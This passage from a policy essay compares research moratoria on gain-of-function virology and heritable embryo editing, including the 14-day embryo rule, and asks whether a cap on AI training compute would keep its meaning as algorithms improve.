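The pause would not have covered a project to make Ebola more contagious, because Ebola was not on the list. Scientists could also keep testing natural strains of the three listed viruses unless they expected the tests to make a strain more dangerous.

The pause stopped a good deal of research that officials soon decided they wanted. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were trying to develop animals that get sick from the virus, which drug developers need to test treatments.

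### Four reviews in seven years

The White House published new guidance in January 2017, and HHS ended its part of the pause that December by adopting a review system based on it. The department now considered what an experiment would produce instead of naming viruses. A proposal needed special review if researchers could reasonably expect to enhance a pathogen until it was both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people, even if the original pathogen didn't infect people. These criteria excluded natural strains, however dangerous they were.

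Some researchers objected that nobody can reasonably anticipate an experiment's result, since an experiment with a predictable result would not be worth doing. Epstein replies that a rule that applies only once the result is known can't prevent anything. Officials don't need certainty to recognise that some experiments are more likely than others to produce a dangerous virus.

By 2024 HHS had reviewed only four projects under this system. Two were left over from the 2014 pause, and the department approved both with changes to reduce the risks. It funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, submitted in 2019, and rejected the fourth in 2024. According to Epstein, the low number surprised the people who had helped write the policy.

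The definition also set a high bar for virulence. The virus that causes COVID-19 kills only a small share of the people it infects, but it spreads very easily and caused a catastrophe. In 2023, the government's advisers recommended including "moderately" virulent and transmissible pathogens too.

### The dispute over Wuhan

NIH paid for some research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. Scientists in Wuhan built hybrids of different bat viruses and tested them in mice engineered to carry a human protein. NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not apply to this grant, and later that the 2017 review system did not apply to its renewal. As a safeguard, NIH did require the scientists to stop and tell the agency if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was based on.

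At a Senate hearing on 20 July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for the grant, insisted that it had not. Epstein thinks they were using different definitions. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, and U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that some of the hybrid viruses were more infectious and harmful in mice. The group is a harsh critic of the research, but Epstein also accepts that the work made the viruses more harmful. Fauci meant research that required special review, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not require it.

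The rules partly supported Fauci because they depended on what experts expected beforehand. A hybrid virus had made mice sicker than its parent virus did, but that did not prove anyone should have predicted it. Once scientists had seen that result, however, it was harder to argue that similar experiments were unlikely to produce another. Epstein concludes that NIH was within its rights because the wording required so much judgement, though others could reasonably have decided differently.

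The tenfold limit was much more precise, but NIH depended on the grant holder to report any breach. In October 2021 the agency told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported that one hybrid virus had made mice sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had included the finding in a 2018 progress report. In January 2025 the US government barred the group from federal funding for five years.

None of this settles where COVID-19 came from. NIH says the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have become the pandemic virus. Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin.

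### The definition widens

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It applied to enhanced pathogens "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" that would probably cause at least moderate disease and might pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal.

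Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus and found it clearer than the old guidance. Epstein was disappointed that it dropped the No Blue Sky principle. He also noticed that it covered changes to "any pathogen" but not pathogens designed from scratch, perhaps with the help of AI, or changes that made a harmless microbe dangerous.

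Universities prepared for the new rules, but on 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to take effect, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace them (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, "could result in significant societal consequences", and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to a useful drug. The result did not have to be capable of causing a pandemic, and "could" is a much easier standard to meet than the "likely" used in 2017.

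NIH suspended more than 40 awards within about two months, and one of its senior officials flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. NIH had flagged twelve of these under the clause on drug resistance.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the scientists were studying resistance that already exists in nature, and some wanted to weaken the bacterium. Their work seems far from what most people feared in 2012, but the wording of the order gave officials a reason to stop it.

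Trump's order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These are almost the same as the outcomes in the order. Research that might lead to one of them can get federal funding only after a new independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban.

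NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Previously, reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if they thought its benefits justified the risks. The new policy appears to rule that out, but a footnote to its definition of dangerous research says to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm. Researchers could use the footnote to argue that a valuable project does not count as "dangerous".

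The ban includes mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear immune systems would not recognise it. Like the Antarctic mining ban, this part of the policy bans something before anybody depends on it. The policy still allows scientists to design dangerous agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation that the government considers a concern.

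Under the policy, agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. Trump's suspension continues until the guidance and the new review system are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, said in September that 40 projects would stay paused and that about half were on tuberculosis.

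Lipsitch was less enthusiastic about this policy than he had been about the 2024 one. He said officials could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

### What virologists say they lost

Virologists have argued since 2012 that the pauses delay research that protects people. Flu viruses mutate in nature whether or not anyone studies them. If scientists know which mutations help bird flu spread between mammals, people who monitor poultry and wild birds can look for those mutations and warn vaccine makers early. Kawaoka said in January 2013 that "the greater risk is not doing research", according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013). Fouchier thought the work could also help show which drugs and vaccines were most effective.

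Microbiologists made the same complaint about the later rules. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology told NIH, on behalf of 40 organisations, that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025). After the new policy came out a year later, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories and better training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

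Supporters of the pauses reply that the early ones did not restrict ordinary surveillance. Scientists could still collect samples from birds and sequence the viruses they found. In 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of critics, asked only for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had measured the risks and compared the work with safer ways of answering the same questions.

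The benefits for surveillance were also uncertain. Fouchier's team had used an Indonesian strain of H5N1 and Kawaoka's a Vietnamese one, and after the pause researchers still wanted to know which mutations would make Egyptian and Chinese strains spread through the air. Warning signs found in one strain may not apply to another. That is a reason to do more such research, but it also means the first studies gave monitors less help than their supporters suggested.

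Michael Osterholm, one of the government's biosecurity advisers, thought Fouchier and Kawaoka should continue. He was more worried that less careful laboratories would copy them, and warned that "all we have to do is be wrong once".

The virologists' complaint was fairly weak in 2012, when the pause affected a few experiments with one virus. It was stronger in 2014, as the MERS exemptions show, and much stronger in 2025. Few of the arguments for stopping Fouchier apply to a scientist looking for new tuberculosis drugs.

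### Researchers who classify their own work

Most of these rules depend on scientists to recognise that their own experiments are covered. A scientist who reports that an experiment is covered faces delay and perhaps a refusal. The agency that wants to fund the work also has a reason to say it isn't covered, since it has usually already decided that the science is good.

This may be why HHS reviewed so few projects after 2017. Epstein cites a survey that asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. But if even a quarter of the 63 were right and worked at different institutions, 15 or more institutions were doing such research while the department reviewed fewer than one project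 a year.

In 2025 NIH tried to correct this by overruling its own specialists. NIH (2025) had told grant holders to check their projects by 30 June. Staff at Fauci's former institute drew up a list and removed the projects they did not consider dangerous, but Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said the staff had acted "inappropriately" and that the pause was temporary. Nearly a dozen of the projects Memoli put back were tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had judged safe, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Treatment Action Group. Overruling the staff made it harder for scientists to protect their colleagues' work, but it also disregarded the expertise needed to tell a dangerous experiment from a routine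 one.

The 2026 policy returns the first decision to scientists and adds penalties. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a project might be covered, and a university official must certify the answer. The new board may audit up to 25 percent of the negative answers each year, though it doesn't have to audit any. A researcher or a whole university can lose federal life-science money for up to five years because of a false answer. A false answer could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtained money dishonestly.

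These penalties will probably make scientists more honest, but they may also make universities abandon any doubtful research. Under the policy, experts must judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", and two honest experts could easily disagree about that. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease, according to the report on Huxiu. Under the ControlAI bill, experts would have to make a similar judgment about whether an AI system's dangerous skills had materially improved.

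### Do exemptions keep growing?

Exemptions did grow at first. In 2016 the government's advisers said activities such as surveillance and vaccine production would not usually need special review, but insisted on it for any study that created a highly contagious and virulent pathogen. The 2017 guidance turned their examples into an exemption, so a pathogen that a scientist enhanced while developing a vaccine did not count as enhanced, however dangerous it was.

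The 2024 policy abolished that exemption, because a virus is equally dangerous whatever its maker intended. It let agency heads waive the rules in an emergency for 180 days at a time, with the option to renew. Epstein thought renewal was unnecessary, since an ordinary review could be completed within 180 days.

Under the July 2026 policy, research for emergencies and national security gets a faster review, not a waiver. But the policy also rules out prohibiting "essential medical products" or defences against biological weapons, and it does not define "essential". Scientists with a promising vaccine will have a strong incentive to interpret that word broadly. Exemptions have not grown steadily, because COVID-19 gave politicians a reason to close them, but politicians may add new ones in the next emergency.

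### Research that the government does not pay for

A president can attach conditions to federal grants without asking Congress, which makes them a quick way to restrict research, but they can't restrain a company that uses its own money. In December 2022, Congress passed a law on oversight of enhanced pathogens, but limited it to federally funded research. Epstein explains that covering private work would require a new law or new regulations under an existing one.

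Trump's order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, including a proposal for any legislation needed. The July 2026 policy still leaves the matter for a group of officials to "explore". Universities that take federal money must tell the government about dangerous research that somebody else funds. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar safeguards, and may find it harder to get grants later if they don't.

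Foreign laboratories are harder to regulate. The policy bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern such as China. That keeps American taxpayers from supporting dangerous work there, but it also gives up the little influence that came with the money. Scientists in Wuhan were subject to the rule that they should stop if a virus grew ten times as well only because NIH was paying them.

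Funding conditions have been effective against academic virologists because most of them depend on grants they could not easily replace. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a government that wanted to stop part of it would need a law.

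## Can a moratorium hold without a treaty? Human embryo editing

The companies that want to edit human embryos also pay for their own research, so a government cannot stop them by withholding grants. Instead they face differing national laws, a European treaty and an unusual clause in the US budget. No worldwide treaty covers embryo editing, yet only one scientist is publicly known to have produced gene-edited children, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

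Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy. The child can pass the change on to later generations. Doctors already edit the genes of some people with sickle cell disease, but that treatment alters blood-forming cells, which patients do not pass on to their children.

### Which step each rule bans

Embryo editing starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinician fertilises eggs in a dish. At about the same time, a scientist injects the eggs with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and hopes the cell will repair the cut with the right sequence. The embryo then grows in the laboratory for five or six days, and the clinician can then transfer it to a womb.

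Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why editing human embryos is still risky. CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinician can remove only a few for testing without destroying it. A clean test therefore doesn't show that the rest of the embryo is healthy. Newer editing tools make fewer errors, but scientists have hardly tested them in human embryos.

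An experiment for basic research can look exactly like preparation for a baby until the embryo is transferred to a uterus. Most rules therefore permit at least some of the laboratory work and ban the transfer.

| Step | Oviedo Convention | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an embryo in the laboratory | Mostly left to national law | No federal ban on privately funded work | Legal with a licence | Legal for research, under ethics guidelines |
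| Growing it past 14 days | Left to national law | No federal ban | A crime | Against the guidelines |
| Transferring it to a womb | Banned | The regulator can't authorise it | A crime | A crime since 2021 |

The Oviedo Convention is a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights that took effect in 1999. Article 13 forbids any intervention that aims "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The convention binds 29 European countries, but not Britain or Germany, which never signed it. *Drawing a line* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) reports that a detailed review of Article 13 upheld the ban.

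The American ban is indirect. Anyone who wants to test a new biological product on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Every year since late 2015, Congress has put a clause in its spending bills that bars the FDA from using its money to receive an application involving a deliberately edited embryo. The House bill for fiscal 2027 repeats the clause, and FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* notes that no such application may take effect.

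Because the clause has to be renewed, it has the same weakness as the Antarctic krill rule. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Even if Congress let it lapse, companies would still need the FDA's permission, so the ban would turn into a licensing system.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Countries agreed much less about laboratory editing, which 23 prohibited and 11 explicitly permitted. Another 56 had relevant policies that did not address it.

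The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, so a scientist could not necessarily be prosecuted in all 75 countries. Some of the researchers work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, and a critic disputed how they had classified France, Mexico and Japan. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier* that they had classified each policy by its wording and had not tried to predict what courts or legislatures might do with it. There seems to have been no full recount since. China has tightened its rules, and South Africans were still debating in November 2026 whether to allow heritable editing in some circumstances.

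### He Jiankui

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos for couples in which the father had HIV. He tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Clinics could already protect these couples' children by washing the father's sperm, so the medical case for taking the risk was weak. He was also defying his profession, since most of the ethics statements reviewed in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* opposed heritable editing at the time.

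Several prominent American scientists knew something of his plans. He told the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about a pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies until after the births became public. At least two Stanford professors also knew what he intended. The university later cleared its staff of misconduct, finding that they had urged him to follow proper scientific practice. None of these scientists is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities, and no international body was responsible for receiving such reports.

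The public found out on 25 November 2018, when Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* reported on an entry he had found in China's clinical trial register. The Associated Press then published an interview it had been holding, and He Jiankui, who was due to speak at a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong that week, released videos announcing the birth of twin girls. It is hard to say whether anyone would have caught him if he had wanted to stay hidden. An edited child looks like any other, and an investigator would need a reason to test the child's DNA and compare it with the parents'.

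China already had a ban, but it was in guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. Prosecutors charged He Jiankui under a broad statute against practising medicine illegally. In December 2019, after a third edited child had been born, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. It also convicted two collaborators. According to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, the three had forged ethics documents.

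A vague law was enough to punish He, contrary to what Hernández might expect, but it had not deterred him. China then made the rule explicit. Since March 2021, its criminal code has covered implanting an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024) reports that new guidelines also prohibit editing research on eggs, sperm or embryos for reproductive purposes.

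He is free and still does gene-editing research, though without government support, the law professor Hank Greely told a 2025 meeting (Foong, 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He Jiankui says the three children are healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently assessed them. The government could imprison him, but it could not undo the edits, which the children may one day pass on.

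### Two calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* lists Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, among them. They wanted national pledges rather than a treaty. Each government would promise to approve no pregnancies involving such editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its people broadly agreed. Laboratory research would continue throughout.

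Governments never set up that system, but Russia's soon faced a similar decision. Later in 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told journalists that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness and implant them. Russia's health ministry said this would be premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have started a pregnancy. Because he disclosed his plans beforehand and said he would seek approval, his government had an easier task than China's.

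In May 2025, three organisations representing the cell and gene therapy industry and its researchers called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members have a commercial reason to want one, since a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in treatments for existing patients. Undark reports that the organisations also estimated it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks, so the moratorium might end before the research needed to justify lifting it is finished.

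### The companies

Several American start-ups emerged in 2025 with plans to edit embryos. Within about a year, two had closed:

- Bootstrap Bio, which wanted to offer edits for intelligence as well as health, stopped operating in late 2025, according to a *WIRED* article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. One of its founders had talked about running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.
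- Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what its cofounder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict".
- Tie launched Origin Genomics the same month. In September the company was testing its technology on cells, as Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported.
- Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Fortune (2025). It says that it is still doing preclinical research. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, described both it and Origin as active in May.

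None of them is known to have started a pregnancy. The closures had more to do with money and quarrels than with the law, but a company that can't legally sell its product at home will find it harder to raise money.

The two remaining companies have considered different ways around the American ban. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter told KQED that Preventive was looking at working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. Origin says it will operate only in the United States. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. These laws seem unlikely to help, because they generally cover only treatments that have passed a first safety trial in people, and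 the budget clause prevents that trial.

Going abroad is more realistic. "Three-person IVF", which combines the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, falls under the same American ban. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after his team had created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure. Ten years later the medical news site STAT found that clinics in countries without rules on it routinely offer it to foreign patients. The American ban moved the practice abroad, and a company could take edited embryos abroad in the same way.

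Private contracts also restrict embryo editing. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base and prime editing, two of the more accurate methods, and told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable use. A company that broke these terms could lose its rights to a valuable tool. But patents expire and apply only in the countries that grant them.

How long the bans last may depend mostly on demand, as with mining in Antarctica. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, based on 19 disorders, that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There are more such couples elsewhere, including perhaps thousands at risk of passing on sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa, but start-ups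 in San Francisco are unlikely to make much money from treating them.

Parents who want taller or cleverer children would be a much bigger market. Max Berry, a cofounder of Nucleostream, argued at a 2025 conference near Berkeley that heritable editing was useful only for enhancement. Many genes each affect intelligence slightly, so experts doubt that editing for it would work. If it did, the bans would face their first serious commercial pressure.

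Permitted research shortens the time a company would need to break the rules. Berry thought a well-funded team working abroad could implant an edited embryo within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, estimated in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. A reckless company could save roughly the difference between those estimates by skipping safety work.

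### Fourteen days

A second rule limits how long scientists may grow an embryo in the laboratory, whether or not they edit it. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a limit of 14 days, the same figure an American ethics board had suggested in 1979. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form, appears at about 14 days. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins, so some people thought it was too early to speak of an individual. The limit was also easy to apply, since it only required counting days.

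In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research altogether, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 Parliament enacted the 14-day limit, created a licensing authority, and set a maximum sentence of ten years for breaking the limit. Several other countries adopted the limit, some in law and some in guidelines.

For decades, nobody could have broken the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab. In the 1980s, scientists could usually keep embryos alive for only a few days. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Some scientists and ethicists immediately suggested reconsidering it.

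Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidelines, which had prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. The 2021 version allows a review committee to consider individual projects if national law permits them and the public broadly supports the research. The society did not suggest a new limit.

Two official bodies have since proposed a limit of 28 days, the Health Council of the Netherlands in 2023 and Britain's fertility regulator in 2024. Supporters want to study the third and fourth weeks, when the first organs begin to form and many pregnancies fail. Scientists can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies, but they have very little tissue from this period. The British limit was still in force in January 2026, and changing it would take an Act of Parliament.

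The primitive streak still appears when it always did, so the moral argument for the limit is as strong or as weak as it was in 1984. But the limit now blocks research that scientists could otherwise do. Changing it could still be seen as ordinary revision, since nobody in 1984 knew what scientists might learn from a three-week-old embryo.

### Embryos without fertilisation

Scientists can also avoid the limit by using stem cells instead of embryos. With the right treatment, stem cells organise themselves into structures that resemble an early embryo. In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna in Israel made models that, after about eight days of growth, looked much like a 14-day embryo. The models involved no egg or sperm, so there was no fertilisation to count from. A 14-day limit that ran from the start of the experiment would have let the team go well beyond the stage that Warnock's committee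 had in mind.

British regulators treat such models as outside the embryo law. Scientists in Britain published a voluntary code in 2024 that forbids putting a model into a womb but leaves the time limit for each project to an oversight committee. Australia's regulator, by contrast, decided that one type of model counted as an embryo under Australian law.

Britain had a similar problem before, when cloning produced embryos without fertilisation. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that it did not cover cloned ones. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. The Court of Appeal then overturned the ruling, and in 2003 the Law Lords agreed that the Act covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had plainly meant to regulate live human embryos however scientists made them. People who want an AI ban to name the end state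 could cite that judgment. Extending the law to embryo models would be harder, because it is unclear whether they are embryos.

### A model for AI?

On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Dido Harding called the Warnock report a British success that the government could repeat for AI. She noted that the 14-day rule had lasted 40 years and was now being debated again (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 26 January she asked the government to set up a similar commission on superintelligence. The minister replied by praising the AI Security Institute, whose work Harding had just described as scientific rather than ethical (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

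Three days later the Labour peer Philip Hunt used her example in a debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He stressed that Warnock had dealt with the moral question before the technology was available, and argued that the rules had given British embryo research a competitive advantage. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer and independent peer, supported a commission but thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

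Harding and Hunt were right that an early rule can be useful. British scientists knew what research was allowed and a regulator could license it, so the limit probably protected research as well as embryos. But Warnock's committee allowed licensed research up to a fixed point instead of proposing a moratorium. That is closer to Schiff's MONITOR Act than to the ban Hunt wanted.

The rule's long life is also weaker evidence than it seems. For the first 32 years, scientists gave up almost nothing by obeying it. Within five years of their getting close to the limit, their main professional body relaxed its guidelines. An AI limit like the one in MIRI's draft would face pressure to relax it from the start, because companies already exceed it and have much more money at stake than embryologists do.

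The consequences of a breach differ too. If a laboratory secretly grew an embryo for 15 days, it would commit a crime that many people would consider a serious wrong, but it would not endanger anyone outside the laboratory. Other laboratories would have little reason to copy it. Warnock's limit could therefore work with ordinary inspections and a small number of licensed laboratories, whereas even one breach of a ban on superintelligence might be disastrous.

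Britain took six years to turn Warnock's report into law. It had the time because embryo culture was improving slowly. If a commission on superintelligence began work in 2027 and the process took as long, the law would pass in 2033. That is the latest of the median dates that Scher and colleagues cited for AI able to automate AI research.

The commission would also have to find a measure as easy to count as days. A human embryo reaches about the same stage two weeks after fertilisation in any laboratory, as it did in 1984. Training compute is just as easy to count, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

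## Would a limit on training compute keep its meaning?

Most proposals for banning a step toward superintelligence limit training compute, largely because people can estimate it before training starts. An engineer who reserves 10,000 chips for two months can calculate beforehand roughly how many operations the run will take, and an inspector can stop the run before it reaches the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting compute instead.

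Training compute has so far been a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which improves performance on many tasks.

Drafters disagree about where to set the limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. The highest is a thousand times the lowest.

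### What 16 chips can do

MIRI's draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Its separate limit of 10²³ for post-training mainly restricts further work on models that existed before the agreement. Anyone could keep a cluster of up to 16 H100 chips without registering it.

Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, six months to reach 10²³, and 18 days to reach 10²².

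Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. They assume the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit ones. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so switching to 8-bit numbers would not give a developer any extra allowance. On either calculation, the owner of 16 unregistered chips would need only weeks to finish a run that requires approval.

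The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. That is 500 times MIRI's limit, and 16 H100s would need about 2,500 years to repeat it. Newer models may have used more, but companies seldom publish the figure. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates what one site could complete in a month. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations, so that data centre could pass MIRI's limit in under four hours.

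The limit would also affect models well behind the leaders. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### How fast the limit loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a standard test of general knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

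*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a common estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Three years contain four and a half halvings:

10²⁴ × 2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵

A developer who obeyed the limit in late 2029 could train a model about as capable as one that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today.

The data behind that estimate end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Most newer estimates are faster. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes direct comparisons of models with similar abilities, which also have a median of about tenfold but range from twofold to 400-fold. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) settled on an overall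 guess of about twentyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ operations would match after three years | Years until 10²⁴ matches 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 |
| 6-fold | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 |

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with existing models. For each of several levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 a year.

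MIRI's draft would have forbidden the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B, which was trained with several times more compute than the draft would allow. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another Chinese model released seven and a half months later, performed better with about a tenth as much training compute, roughly 8 × 10²³ operations. The draft could have allowed this second model, with approval.

A reader objected that Scher's method was unreliable because its results for different levels ranged from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. The reader also suspected that developers had tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks. Those are serious problems for any particular figure, but even this reader thought threefold was too low for catching up.

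All these estimates come from years when companies were training ever larger models, which a worldwide limit would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If later advances work the same way, developers confined to 10²⁴ operations would miss much of the benefit, and the limit would loosen more slowly than the estimates suggest.

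That would strengthen the case for a cap, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of MIRI's limit. Much of the progress also seems to come from better training data, which may not need larger runs. A single country's limit would benefit less from this effect, because foreign companies would keep training larger models and others could learn from them.

### Getting more out of a permitted run

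In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. MIRI's draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's weights, so the compute a large model uses to write examples for a small one apparently doesn't count toward the limit. A worldwide limit would stop developers from training larger models to distill, but they could still distill existing ones. Many of the models that have already passed 10²⁴ have published weights.

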